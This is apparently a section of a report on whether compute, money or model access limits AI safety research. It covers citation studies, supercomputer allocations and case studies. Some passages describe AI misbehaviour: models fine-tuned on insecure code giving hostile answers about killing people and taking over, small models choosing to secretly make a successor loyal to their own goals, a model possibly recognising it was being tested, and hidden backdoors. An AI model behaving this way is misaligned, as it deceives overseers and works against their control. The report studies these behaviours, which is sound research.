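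A researcher's results after a grant are poor evidence of what the grant caused. Funders choose people they expect to do well, and some would have done well anyway. Researchers also often receive cash, chips, advice and a well-known backer together, which makes the effect of each hard to separate. Since 2024, better AI agents have made researchers more productive at the same salary, and chips have become more expensive to rent, so the same compute budget buys less.

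The 41 rejected finalists would make a better comparison. UK AISI could follow the proposals that narrowly missed an award and those that narrowly won one, and count how many projects went ahead. If most of those that narrowly missed went ahead anyway, money from this fund was not their binding constraint. To separate the effect of money from that of compute, UK AISI could, for example, give 60 future grantees an extra £50,000 each, at a total cost of £3 million, and choose by lot who received cash and who received computing credits.

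## Publication studies: computing, topics and citations

If a shortage of computing holds research back, it should affect what researchers publish. Groups with more chips might write more papers or better ones, or take on questions that others can't study. Most studies of these effects cover AI research or science as a whole, and only a few look at safety papers.

### Fewer academic teams at the large end

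Academic laboratories built about 65% of the largest notable AI models in the early 2010s, but only about 10% by the early 2020s. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated these shares from a dataset of 650 models, and counted a model as large if its compute was in the top quarter for its time. Of the 23 models with over a billion parameters that appeared in 2022, companies working alone built 16 and universities working alone built one.

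Academics can study a topic without building its largest models, so the team also examined about 1.2 million publications in 25 branches of machine learning from 2012 to 2021. Because it could not measure the compute behind so many papers, it counted words in the abstracts that suggest heavy computing, such as "GPU", "billion" and "large-scale". Where these words were 10% more common, the share of papers by academic-only teams was 1.73% lower, so a share of 70% would instead be 68.8%.

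This is a much smaller change than the one in model building. Over the decade, the words became 18% more common in academic abstracts and 33% more common in company abstracts. By the study's estimate, this growth would lower the academic-only share by only 3–6%. The link was stronger in language modelling, where most experimental safety research now takes place, but even there a 10% rise in the words was associated with a fall of only 2.76% in that share.

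The word count is a crude measure. The list includes "days", "memory" and "expensive", which could appear in a paper that used a single GPU. Besiroglu and colleagues also chose the words from abstracts about very large models, so the list may partly reflect how companies write. And if a professor writes a paper with a Google engineer, the academic-only count excludes it, even though the professor is still working on the topic.

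The pattern doesn't show that compute was the cause either, because companies were also drawn to profitable topics. *A narrowing of AI research?* (2020) found companies overrepresented in research on advertising, recommendation systems and hardware for deep learning (the method behind today's AI models). In *The De-democratization of AI*, Ahmed and Wahed (2020) tried to isolate the effect of compute. They estimated how participation in AI research would have developed if a model trained on GPUs had not done unexpectedly well in a 2012 image-recognition contest. Large companies and elite universities participated more than estimated, while universities ranked between 201 and 500 in the world participated less.

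The surprise makes it unlikely that these organisations were already changing course for other reasons. But the contest also showed companies that deep learning could be valuable, which gave them a reason to hire researchers and collect data. Ahmed and Wahed used text analysis to argue that access to compute drove the divergence, though the contest alone is not enough to separate the effect of compute from the effects of everything else that companies bought afterwards.

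Many academics responded by studying models that companies had already trained. Google released the language model BERT in 2018, and between 2019 and 2021 the number of papers studying BERT or its relatives at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, more than tripled to 65. Using existing models spared universities the cost of pretraining, but it prevented them from studying how different training text would have changed a model.

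### Papers with more GPUs

Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, looked for a link between computing and success. They identified 5,889 papers about foundation models (large general-purpose models that people adapt to many tasks) among the 34,828 accepted at eight leading conferences between 2022 and 2024. Only about one paper in six gave the number of GPUs.

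The team surveyed 229 first authors about 312 papers to find information missing from the papers. The authors supplied the number of GPUs for 288. Two researchers who read the same papers found the number in 172, and the language model that collected data for the main study found it in only 116. For 140 papers, the team had both a published number and one from the author. The author's number was higher for 65 of these, sometimes because it included GPUs used for experiments left out of the final version. Random errors of this kind usually make a relationship look weaker than it is.

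The accepted papers used a median of four GPUs. Hao and colleagues found that citations were only modestly related to the number of GPUs and more strongly related to total computing power. But they were comparing institutions, and a famous laboratory attracts good students and readers as well as chips. Its papers would probably get more citations than most even with ordinary hardware.

They also conclude that papers using more GPUs are more likely to be accepted. The direct evidence comes from ICLR, the only one of the eight conferences that publishes the papers it rejects. Its 613 rejected or withdrawn papers on foundation models used less computing and had fewer authors on average than the accepted papers, but the two groups overlapped almost completely.

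A larger study of language research dealt with some of these problems. Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, examined 13,921 papers from three leading conferences between 2020 and 2025. (This is a different Chen from the one who tested automated safety researchers.) They defined a paper's computing capability as

$$C=\max_g\,(n_g\times p_g)$$

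where *n<sub>g</sub>* is the number of GPUs of type *g* in one set-up and *p<sub>g</sub>* is the peak speed of each. Suppose a paper reports one experiment on eight A100s and another on two H100s. An A100 can do at most 312 trillion calculations a second and an H100 about 989 trillion, so the eight A100s, at 2,496 trillion, set the paper's score. The measure ignores how long the chips ran. A ten-minute test and a month of training get the same score if they use the same machine.

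The main analysis covered 2,194 papers from 2020 to 2023 that reported both the type and number of GPUs. It compared papers on the same topic from the same year, and adjusted for conference and team size. Ten times the computing capability was associated with a citation ranking 3.5 percentile points higher. A different method of ranking papers against their field gave a difference of 1.3 points, which chance could explain.

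Computing was also far more concentrated than citations. In each year from 2020 to 2023, the 20% of papers with the most computing capability had at least 84% of the total capability but at most 32% of the citations. Of these papers, 14.5% were among the most cited 10%, compared with 9.1% of the other papers.

Computing can look much more important in the same data when citations are counted instead of papers being ranked. Chen, Bao and colleagues found that ten times the capability went with 61% more citations. The two results are compatible because a few papers collect an enormous number of citations. A paper that goes from 1,000 citations to 2,000 hardly changes its rank but raises the average a lot. If progress in safety comes mostly from a few very influential papers, the 61% is more relevant than the 3.5 points.

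Even so, ten times the computing is expensive. The median project in Hao and colleagues' survey took 123 days. Renting four A100s for that long would cost about $19,000 at November's price, and renting 40 would cost about $194,000. The extra $174,000 would pay a researcher on $250,000 a year for more than eight months. We can't say whether the computing or the researcher would add more, because neither study estimates what another researcher would contribute.

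Some of the link may exist because strong groups have more of everything. Chen, Bao and colleagues tested this with 2,077 papers that had fuller records. Adjusting for the authors' past citations, the team's experience and its institutions' standing reduced the rise from 3.1 percentile points to 2.7. Reputation explains part of the link, but citation records don't measure the quality of ideas, and people with good ideas may find it easier to get chips.

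### Why the results can all be right

These studies conflict less than their titles suggest, because they measure different things. Besiroglu and colleagues asked who works on compute-heavy topics, while Chen, Bao and colleagues asked which papers do best within a topic. Computing could decide who gets into a field but have little effect on which papers do best there.

Suppose ten groups want to pretrain models on filtered text, but only two can get the chips. Those two publish their results, and the other eight write good papers about existing models instead. If all ten papers get 40 citations, access to computing appears to make no difference, even though eight experiments never took place. Publication studies cannot count those experiments directly, though surveys such as CSET's can cover some of them.

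Looking only at published papers can also hide some of the benefit of computing. If reviewers accept small experiments only when the idea behind them is unusually good, accepted papers with few GPUs will have better ideas than those with many. The close overlap between accepted and rejected papers at ICLR suggests that the effect is modest, at least at that conference.

A growing share of computing also leaves no record of GPUs. A researcher who sends a million questions to a company's model uses a lot of computing, but her paper may list no hardware. Chen, Bao and colleagues treated such papers as missing data rather than as papers that used no computing. This matters more for recent safety research, which often depends on paid models, than for the 2020–2023 papers in their main analysis.

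### When a formula cut the hours

The best evidence on what extra computing does comes from XSEDE, the NSF programme that ACCESS replaced in 2022. A committee first recommended how many hours each project needed, without knowing how much time was available or what other projects had asked for. Staff then used a formula to cut the recommendations to fit the supply. How much a project lost therefore depended partly on how busy the machines were that quarter, which was unrelated to the project's quality.

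Boudou and McKeon (2024), in *Innovation Under Resource Constraints*, treated these cuts as something close to an experiment. They studied 711 projects that began between 2015 and 2022, adjusting for the recommended hours, the field, the starting year and the share of NSF funding, which also affected the formula. A project that received ten percentage points more of its recommended computing produced about 15% more papers, or roughly one more for the average project, which produced 6.4.

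The effect is surprisingly large. A project that goes from 90% of its recommended hours to all of them gets 11% more computing but publishes 15% more, with no extra staff. This may be because some simulations are worthless below a certain size. But Boudou and McKeon counted only papers that acknowledged XSEDE or that researchers had reported to it. A group that lost hours might have finished the work on its university's cluster and acknowledged the university instead. Its total output would then have fallen less than its counted output.

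The size of the cut didn't predict whether a project had any XSEDE papers. Shortages therefore seem to have reduced projects' output more often than they stopped projects entirely, as the surveys also suggested.

Researchers who received more of their recommended computing hours also chose different topics. For every additional ten percentage points they received, their papers covered subjects that other XSEDE researchers had studied about 5% less. Their most adventurous papers also differed more from the researchers' own earlier work. Average citations didn't change significantly, and the least-cited paper from each project got fewer citations. Extra computing may have supported unusual research that few people were yet ready to cite, and a study of citations alone would have missed that benefit.

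This also casts doubt on simpler comparisons. *Peer comparison of XSEDE and NCAR publication data*, by von Laszewski, Wang and colleagues, found that papers by users of XSEDE and of another American research computing centre attracted more citations than other papers in the same journals. But XSEDE chose its users by competition. If computing hours alone had produced the extra citations, projects that received more hours should have gained citations too. Publication totals are even weaker evidence. ACCESS's *Impact* counts 4,542 publications that cite the programme, but not how many of them would have been written without it.

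Few of the XSEDE projects resembled AI safety research. The largest group was in materials research, and many users ran simulations that had to run on a single very large machine. Boudou and McKeon stress that these researchers had few alternatives. They contrast this with earlier studies of grants from the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research. In those studies, winning a grant added little to a researcher's output, apparently because unsuccessful applicants found money elsewhere.

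That contrast supports the theory that donated hours help most when people can't buy them. It doesn't show that computing is worth more than money in general, because the two studies cover different sciences and nobody offered the XSEDE users cash. A safety researcher who needs eight GPUs can usually rent them, so extra hours on a national machine would probably add less to her output than they did for a physicist running a huge simulation.

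An older study, *Assessing the effect of high performance computing capabilities on academic research output* (Apon, Ngo and colleagues, 2015), supports the same conclusion. It compared universities that had their own supercomputers with universities that didn't. HPCwire's *Making the Case for HPC Just Got Easier* (2015) gives the sample as 212 institutions. Universities with supercomputers did more efficient research in chemistry, physics and civil engineering, but not in computer science. They were also more efficient in history, where few people use a supercomputer, so some of the difference probably comes from the universities' wealth rather than their machines. The computer science result predates the field's heavy dependence on GPUs and might well be different now.

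NAIRR could provide a better test. Its committee can also award fewer hours than a project needs, so if the committee recorded its recommendations before considering how many hours were available, someone could repeat Boudou and McKeon's method with AI projects and count the safety papers separately.

### What safety papers are about

Besiroglu and colleagues base their case for public computing on the worry that companies may leave safety work undone. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) partly check this by sorting 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Of these, 31 were about better ways to train models with human feedback, 19 were about interpretability, ten were about robustness (how models cope with unusual inputs), and nine were about safety evaluations.

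The companies had published one paper on building small models with deliberate faults, two on systems that are safe by design, and none on the risks that arise when AI systems interact. Delaney and colleagues expected these three areas to stay neglected because companies had little to gain from them in reputation, regulation or better products. Companies have more to gain from research on training with human feedback, which also makes chatbots more helpful.

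Research in the neglected areas is not especially expensive, since much of it involves small models or proofs. The companies with the most computing passed these topics over, so a shortage of computing can't be the reason. If universities are to fill the gaps, most of these projects would need funding for salaries before they needed large amounts of computing. Delaney and colleagues suggest that universities are well suited to interpretability, where researchers can improve their methods without using the largest models.

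The counts are more than two years old and leave out companies' unpublished research. They also depend on what counts as safety. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a review of a broader literature, found many papers on safe reinforcement learning, which has no category of its own in Delaney and colleagues' list.

Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) compared companies with universities in a larger count, *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI published between January 2020 and March 2025 by five companies and six American universities. With the help of a language model, they classified 1,178 as safety and reliability research, and they divided credit for joint papers between institutions. Safety made up 16% of the companies' papers and 12% of the universities'. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations for this work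 than any of the universities.

Company papers were mostly about alignment and testing, while universities did nearly all the influential work on ethics and bias. The team also searched titles and abstracts for risks that appear once people use a system. The ratios in the table are calculated from the team's counts.

| Subject | University papers | Company papers | University papers per company paper |
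|---|---|---|---|
| All generative AI | 3,578 | 1,527 | 2.3 |
| Misinformation | 53 | 8 | 6.6 |
| Medicine | 53 | 9 | 5.9 |
| Finance | 36 | 9 | 4.0 |
| Persuasion, flattery and similar behaviour | 16 | 6 | 2.7 |
| Hallucinations and other errors | 28 | 24 | 1.2 |

Companies published relatively more on errors, which make their products worse, than on misinformation, which mostly harms other people. Commercial interest seems to explain this better than compute does, since none of these subjects obviously needs more chips than the others. But some of the numbers are very small, and a keyword search will miss papers that use other words. Strauss and colleagues also argue for more public access to company data, and the gaps they found support their case.

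Neither count includes nonprofits or government institutes, so *Deep Ignorance* would appear in Strauss and colleagues' data only if one of its authors worked at a listed company or university. Neither count measures how much computing a safety paper used. The closest figure comes from Hao and colleagues. In their data, security papers had a lower median number of GPUs than other papers on foundation models, though the difference could be due to chance.

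For some of these subjects, the scarce resource is information about how people use AI systems. Companies have records of conversations, failures and complaints, while outsiders mostly work with old or heavily summarised chat records and incidents that reach the press. Even so, universities devoted a slightly larger share of their papers to these risks than companies did, 6% against 4%. A researcher who wants to know whether a popular chatbot flatters lonely users into relying on it can test the model for a few hundred dollars, but only the company can see what happens over months of real conversations.

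## Case studies: projects that computing or model access made possible or ruled out

Individual papers sometimes show why a project went ahead, which counts of papers can't. In them, researchers may thank whoever lent them chips and explain what they had to leave out. Most of the evidence about what was impossible comes from the limits researchers describe in work they finished.

### Two pretraining studies, one on rented chips and one on lent chips

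Britain's Isambard supercomputers played only a small part in *Deep Ignorance*. O'Brien and colleagues did all their pretraining under a $476,000 computing contract. They developed the filters on chips that the cloud company CoreWeave had donated to EleutherAI, and used Isambard only for their attempts to restore the knowledge that filtering had removed.

Each full training run took about 15,600 H100-hours, or five days on 128 chips, compared with the 11,300 H100-hours estimated from Khandelwal and colleagues' timings. The smallest useful version of the experiment needs one filtered and one unfiltered model. At $3 per H100-hour, it costs about $94,000, up from the earlier estimate of $68,000.

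At $3 an hour, the models the group released would account for less than half of the contract. They came from four long pretraining runs and eight shorter final stages, which would take about 68,000 H100-hours at the same speed and cost $205,000. The group may have paid a higher rate, or the rest of the money may have gone on trials, failed runs and idle time, since the researchers did run into hardware faults. If trials and failures explain the whole difference, the contract cost 2.3 times as much as the final models, far below the tenfold multiple estimated for OpenAI.

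O'Brien and colleagues stopped training early partly to save money. Either more cash or free GPU-hours would have let them train on more text, provided they kept their engineers. Neither money nor GPU-hours would quickly have replaced the expert-made biology papers and test questions they borrowed, which came from a collection that had cost another group over $200,000.

A follow-up project relied much more on borrowed chips. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) asked whether models behave worse because their training text contains so much about dangerous AI. They compared four models, the same size as those in *Deep Ignorance*, that differed only in their training text about AI. One was trained on ordinary web text, and another on web text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus about 1% invented documents, which showed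 AI systems behaving well for one model and badly for the other.

The researchers then gave the models thousands of dilemmas with two possible actions. In one, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to its own. The model trained on ordinary text chose the bad action 45% of the time. Removing the discussion of AI from that text lowered this to 31%, documents about badly behaved AI raised it to 51%, and documents about well-behaved AI lowered it to 9%. On dilemmas that the invented documents didn't cover, those about well-behaved AI still cut the rate from 40% to 6%, while those about badly behaved AI made no difference. Small models' choices between two actions are weak evidence about how a capable agent would act, but the effect of the documents about well-behaved AI is large.

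Tice and colleagues trained on 256 of Isambard-AI's Nvidia GH200 chips. Each run took about 20,000 GPU-hours, and they put the cost at $35,000 a run, assuming $1.75 an hour. They saved one run by starting their baseline from the unfiltered *Deep Ignorance* model. That left at least four runs, including one that combined filtering with the good documents, for a total of about 80,000 GPU-hours. All of Isambard-AI could supply that in 15 hours.

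Tice and colleagues write in their acknowledgements that the work was possible only because of support from Lindley Lentati, Cambridge Inference and the Bristol Centre for Supercomputing, which gave them access to Isambard. In principle, they could have paid for computing instead. The four runs would have cost $140,000 at the assumed price, and O'Brien and colleagues had already spent more than that on rented chips. We don't know whether Tice's group could have raised the money.

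Even with Isambard, the group lacked the resources to train each model more than once. After the further training that turns a raw model into a chatbot, the model trained on text about badly behaved AI chose the bad action less often than the ordinary model did, 27% of the time against 35%. Training more copies would show whether this odd result was due to chance. Two more of each of the four new models would take 160,000 GPU-hours, or about 30 hours on the full machine.

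Free supercomputer hours would not have covered everything either, because some of the 15 million invented documents came from private OpenAI and Google models, which a national supercomputer can't run. The second project also drew on experience from *Deep Ignorance*. Kyle O'Brien, who led the pretraining for *Deep Ignorance*, is an author of both papers, and the second group used the same training software and nearly the same settings.

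Part of the question was much cheaper to answer. The researchers took the ordinary model and trained it on a billion extra tokens at the end, half of them from the good documents. Its rate of bad choices fell to 1%, then was 15% after chatbot training, close to the 13% from using the documents throughout. The extra training would take only about 35 GPU-hours, so a group with an open-weight model, suitable documents and roughly $100 for computing could have found that the documents work. That group could not have tested whether the AI stories already in ordinary text do harm, because removing them means training a model from the start.

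### A discovery that cost little

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on insecure computer code and found that it then gave hostile answers to questions unrelated to code, some of them about killing people and taking over the world. They called this emergent misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026). On the original eight questions, their insecure-code model gave misaligned answers 7.5% of the time, compared with 0.2% for a model they trained on secure code.

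Experiments of this kind need few chips. Schreiber and Goldstein trained each open-weight model on only 5,400 examples. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025), which looks for ways to prevent the effect, used about 1,000 GPU-hours, not counting preliminary experiments, and each experiment fitted on a single A100 or A40. Even if all those hours were on A100s, they would cost $1,640 at November's rental price. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) compares eight open-weight models, each fine-tuned separately on 13 sets of harmful examples and 12 matching harmless sets. This produced 200 fine-tuned models, though the researchers trained each only once.

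The original discovery also depended on OpenAI letting customers fine-tune GPT-4o. OpenAI sold fine-tuning as a service, so a researcher with a modest budget could use it. GPU-hours on a national cluster would not have helped, because GPT-4o is a closed model.

The service also limited what researchers could learn. With open-weight models, Schreiber and Goldstein saved a copy every few steps to see when the hostility appeared. In five of the seven cases where it did, stopping earlier would have avoided it while keeping at least 90% of what the model had learned about the coding task. They couldn't look for such a point in GPT-4o because OpenAI returns only the finished model. Instead they made each training adjustment much smaller, which removed 76.5% of the misalignment. They tested no other closed model, they say, because Anthropic and Google didn't offer fine-tuning services.

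A group with only small models probably could not have made the discovery reliably using insecure code. Schreiber and Goldstein trained most of their 12 open-weight models twice, and only two, both with more than 200 billion parameters, became misaligned both times. When they used reckless medical advice instead, all 12 models became misaligned, although the larger ones still changed more.

*Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) puts the threshold much lower, between 14 and 32 billion parameters in the Qwen2.5 family. It also reports that the effect depended on the fine-tuning method. Researchers often save compute by leaving the original parameters unchanged and training a small add-on. The effect was strongest with the smallest add-on and almost vanished as the add-on grew and the results approached those of retraining the whole model. A group with enough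 chips to retrain every parameter might therefore have missed the effect in that model.

These results are some of the little direct evidence on how much safety researchers can learn from small experiments. For this one phenomenon, the answer depends on the training examples and the method, so a funder could not have predicted how much compute the discovery would take.

### Sharing one copy of a large model

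Anyone can download Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from 2024, but few academics can run it. Its 405 billion parameters, at two bytes each, take up 810 gigabytes of memory, slightly more than ten H100s can hold. In practice a group would rent two servers with eight chips each. At $3 per chip per hour, that comes to $48 an hour, or about $420,000 for a year, including the time the chips sit idle while researchers study their results.

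The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), which NAIRR supports, lets many groups use the same running copy of a model. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) describes how it works. A researcher writes an experiment on her own computer. The software converts it into a list of operations and sends them to NDIF, which carries them out while the model runs and returns only the values she asked for. Her changes affect only her own experiment. In the paper's example, raising the activations of three artificial neurons in one layer of a smaller Llama model makes it complete "The truth is the" with "lie".

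With NDIF, researchers also don't have to wait for the model to load. In tests on models with up to 66 billion parameters, NDIF was faster than running the experiment on a high-performance computer when the model had at least 3 billion parameters.

A group could rent the 16 chips with more cash or get them free through a national allocation, but it would still need someone who can spread a model across several machines and fit an experiment into it. NDIF, which runs mainly on DeltaAI with money from NSF, supplies that engineering along with the chips. If 50 groups shared a copy of the model that cost $420,000 a year to run, each group's share would be $8,400, which would pay for less than eight days of the two servers. In this case, public computing probably does more for research than the same money split into grants.

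It is harder to judge how many researchers want this. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues examined 184 interpretability papers and found that 60.6% of those since February 2023 studied models that scored below 40% on a widely used knowledge test, although much better open-weight models were available. They think engineering barriers may be part of the reason. But small models are also easier to understand, so a student might choose one even if she could use a large one for free. It would help to know how many NDIF users had previously worked only on small models.

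Researchers can't use NDIF to examine closed models such as Claude. Its designers believe companies could install a similar system without releasing their models' parameters, and Anthropic's staff can already examine large models remotely with an internal tool called Garçon. So something other than a lack of software keeps outsiders from doing the same.

### When a company has to agree

Before Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, it let two outside groups test the model: the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, a nonprofit that studies deception by AI systems. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that both had less than a week. Apollo measured low rates of deception but worried that the model might have recognised the tests. More funding or computing would not have given Apollo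 more time with the model.

Charnock and colleagues divide access to a model into three levels.

| Level | What an outsider can do | What this makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Send text and read the replies, sometimes with the model's written reasoning or with safeguards switched off | Testing how the model behaves |
| Grey-box | See the probabilities of possible next words and some internal activity, and fine-tune on chosen data | Measuring behaviour more precisely and bringing out hidden abilities |
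| White-box | See and change all internal activity, and fine-tune by any method | Looking for internal signs of lying, and attacking the model from inside |

They treat information and time as separate questions. An evaluator may need to know what was in the training data, how the safeguards work and what the company's own tests found. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. The terms for types of access are not settled. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) places custom fine-tuning in a further category, "outside-the-box" access, along with source code, training data and company documents.

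Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue for deeper access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. Rare behaviour can take a long time to find through black-box testing. Suppose a model gives a dangerous reply to a certain question once in 10,000 attempts. An outsider who can only read replies needs about 30,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it. If the dangerous reply starts with a recognisable word, an outsider who can see the probability of each possible first word may need only one query.

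A refusal can also hide an ability. A model that declines to explain how to make a weapon may be unable to, or it may be able to but have learned to refuse. Fine-tuning can remove the refusals and show which is true. Backdoors are even harder to detect, because a tester who doesn't know the trigger is unlikely to type it by chance.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit. Black-box tests show how the actual system behaves, work on any model, and carry fewer risks than deeper access. This is compatible with Casper and colleagues' view, because a minimum need not be enough for every purpose. Researchers can test for sycophancy using a model's replies alone, but they would probably also want to examine Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal activity to find out whether it had recognised that Apollo was testing it.

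Companies have legitimate reasons to hesitate before giving outsiders access to their models. Outsiders who see word probabilities can work out parts of a model's design. A dishonest evaluator could use a version without safeguards to plan a cyberattack, and one who works for several companies might accidentally carry secrets between them. Supervising visitors takes time from staff who may be busy preparing a release. A model can also change so much in 20 business days that the test results no longer apply to the released version.

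Charnock and colleagues answer that a company can keep the parameters on its own servers and let evaluators use selected tools through an interface. It can also issue temporary accounts, record everything the evaluators do, and have them work in its offices under confidentiality agreements. Other industries already use such precautions with auditors, so the proposal is plausible. But some technical methods for protecting secrets are still too slow or awkward for large models, and the paper reports no trial of white-box access at a leading company. Casper also co-wrote the paper, so it does not independently confirm his earlier argument.

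### Who gets access

In 2025 and 2026 a few trusted organisations received the deepest access. *Frontier AI Auditing* cites the American and British government institutes' testing of OpenAI and Anthropic models, and pilot projects with Apollo and METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do. Even these groups depend on what a company chooses to share. OpenAI told METR that nothing in OpenAI's internal results contradicted METR's findings, and Charnock and colleagues class this kind of assurance as the lowest level of disclosure. Google DeepMind often mentions outside testing without naming the testers, so other researchers can't ask them what they saw.

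Programmes open to more applicants mostly pay for access that customers can already buy. The API credits that OpenAI gives its safety fellows, for example, don't let them study the internal activity of its models.

The credits from Thinking Machines Lab allow deeper work because they are for open-weight models. The company suggests studying emergent misalignment, including whether ordinary fine-tuning could cause it by accident. A researcher could use the credits to repeat Schreiber and Goldstein's experiments with new examples, but not to examine a closed model from another company.

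The leading companies don't sell white-box access at any published price, so a larger grant or a national cluster wouldn't secure it. If a competitor obtained a model's parameters, the company could lose far more than a research group could pay. A government institute probably gets further because it can offer security expertise and because companies want good relations with a possible regulator. If a company agreed to let evaluators in, a funder could still help indirectly by paying for secure offices or for the employee who supervises them.

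### How far open-weight models can replace closed ones

O'Brien and colleagues estimated in 2025 that open-weight models were six to twelve months behind closed ones in capability. Models that far behind are often good enough for studying general questions about how language models work. Schreiber and Goldstein found that insecure code had a larger effect on DeepSeek-V3.1, which anyone can download, than on GPT-4o (3.7 points on a ten-point scale, compared with 2.4). Researchers no longer need access to OpenAI's models to study what causes emergent misalignment.

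A researcher who uses a better open-weight model may need more chips. Just storing DeepSeek-V3.1's 671 billion parameters at two bytes each takes 17 H100s. Better open-weight models can therefore replace a shortage of model access with a shortage of compute, which money, a public cluster or a shared service like NDIF can relieve.

Some questions remain out of reach. No open-weight model can show whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised Apollo's tests, or whether one company's safeguards work.

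### OpenAI's promise to its own researchers

People inside a company can have access to its models and still lack computing time. In July 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike to work out how to control AI systems much more capable than people. It promised the team, over four years, 20% of the compute it had secured by then.

Both leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote publicly that his group had sometimes struggled for compute. Fortune reported the same month that the team had never received anything close to 20% and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests for GPUs, according to people familiar with the team. These accounts come mainly from one side of a dispute, and outsiders would need OpenAI's usage records to check them.

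If the accounts are right, compute was the binding constraint on OpenAI's Superalignment team because managers didn't allocate it enough chips, not because chips were too expensive. The team worked with private models on OpenAI's machines, so it couldn't switch suppliers as a university group could, and a donor's million dollars would have achieved little unless managers also released the chips. Giving the team chips left fewer for training and running the company's products.

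The promise was also smaller than it sounded, because it covered only the compute OpenAI had already secured. If a company's computing doubles every year, a fifth of the original amount is 1.25% of the total after four years. The announcement also didn't set an amount for each year, so managers could give the team little at first and still say the rest would come later. A promise of a certain number of GPU-hours every three months would have been much easier to check.

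By late 2025 OpenAI still had no named successor to the team, according to Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*. Its safety researchers worked in several groups, and the company was planning another group to work on misalignment. Leike was leading a team at Anthropic. Arb Research puts safety teams at less than 5% of staff at each of five leading companies, but that share doesn't show how many chips the teams can use.

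The review also quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying that he can rarely get anybody to work on anything, because researchers work on what they want. If so, allocating chips may be one of the main ways managers influence research, but nobody outside the company can see which requests for chips the managers refuse.
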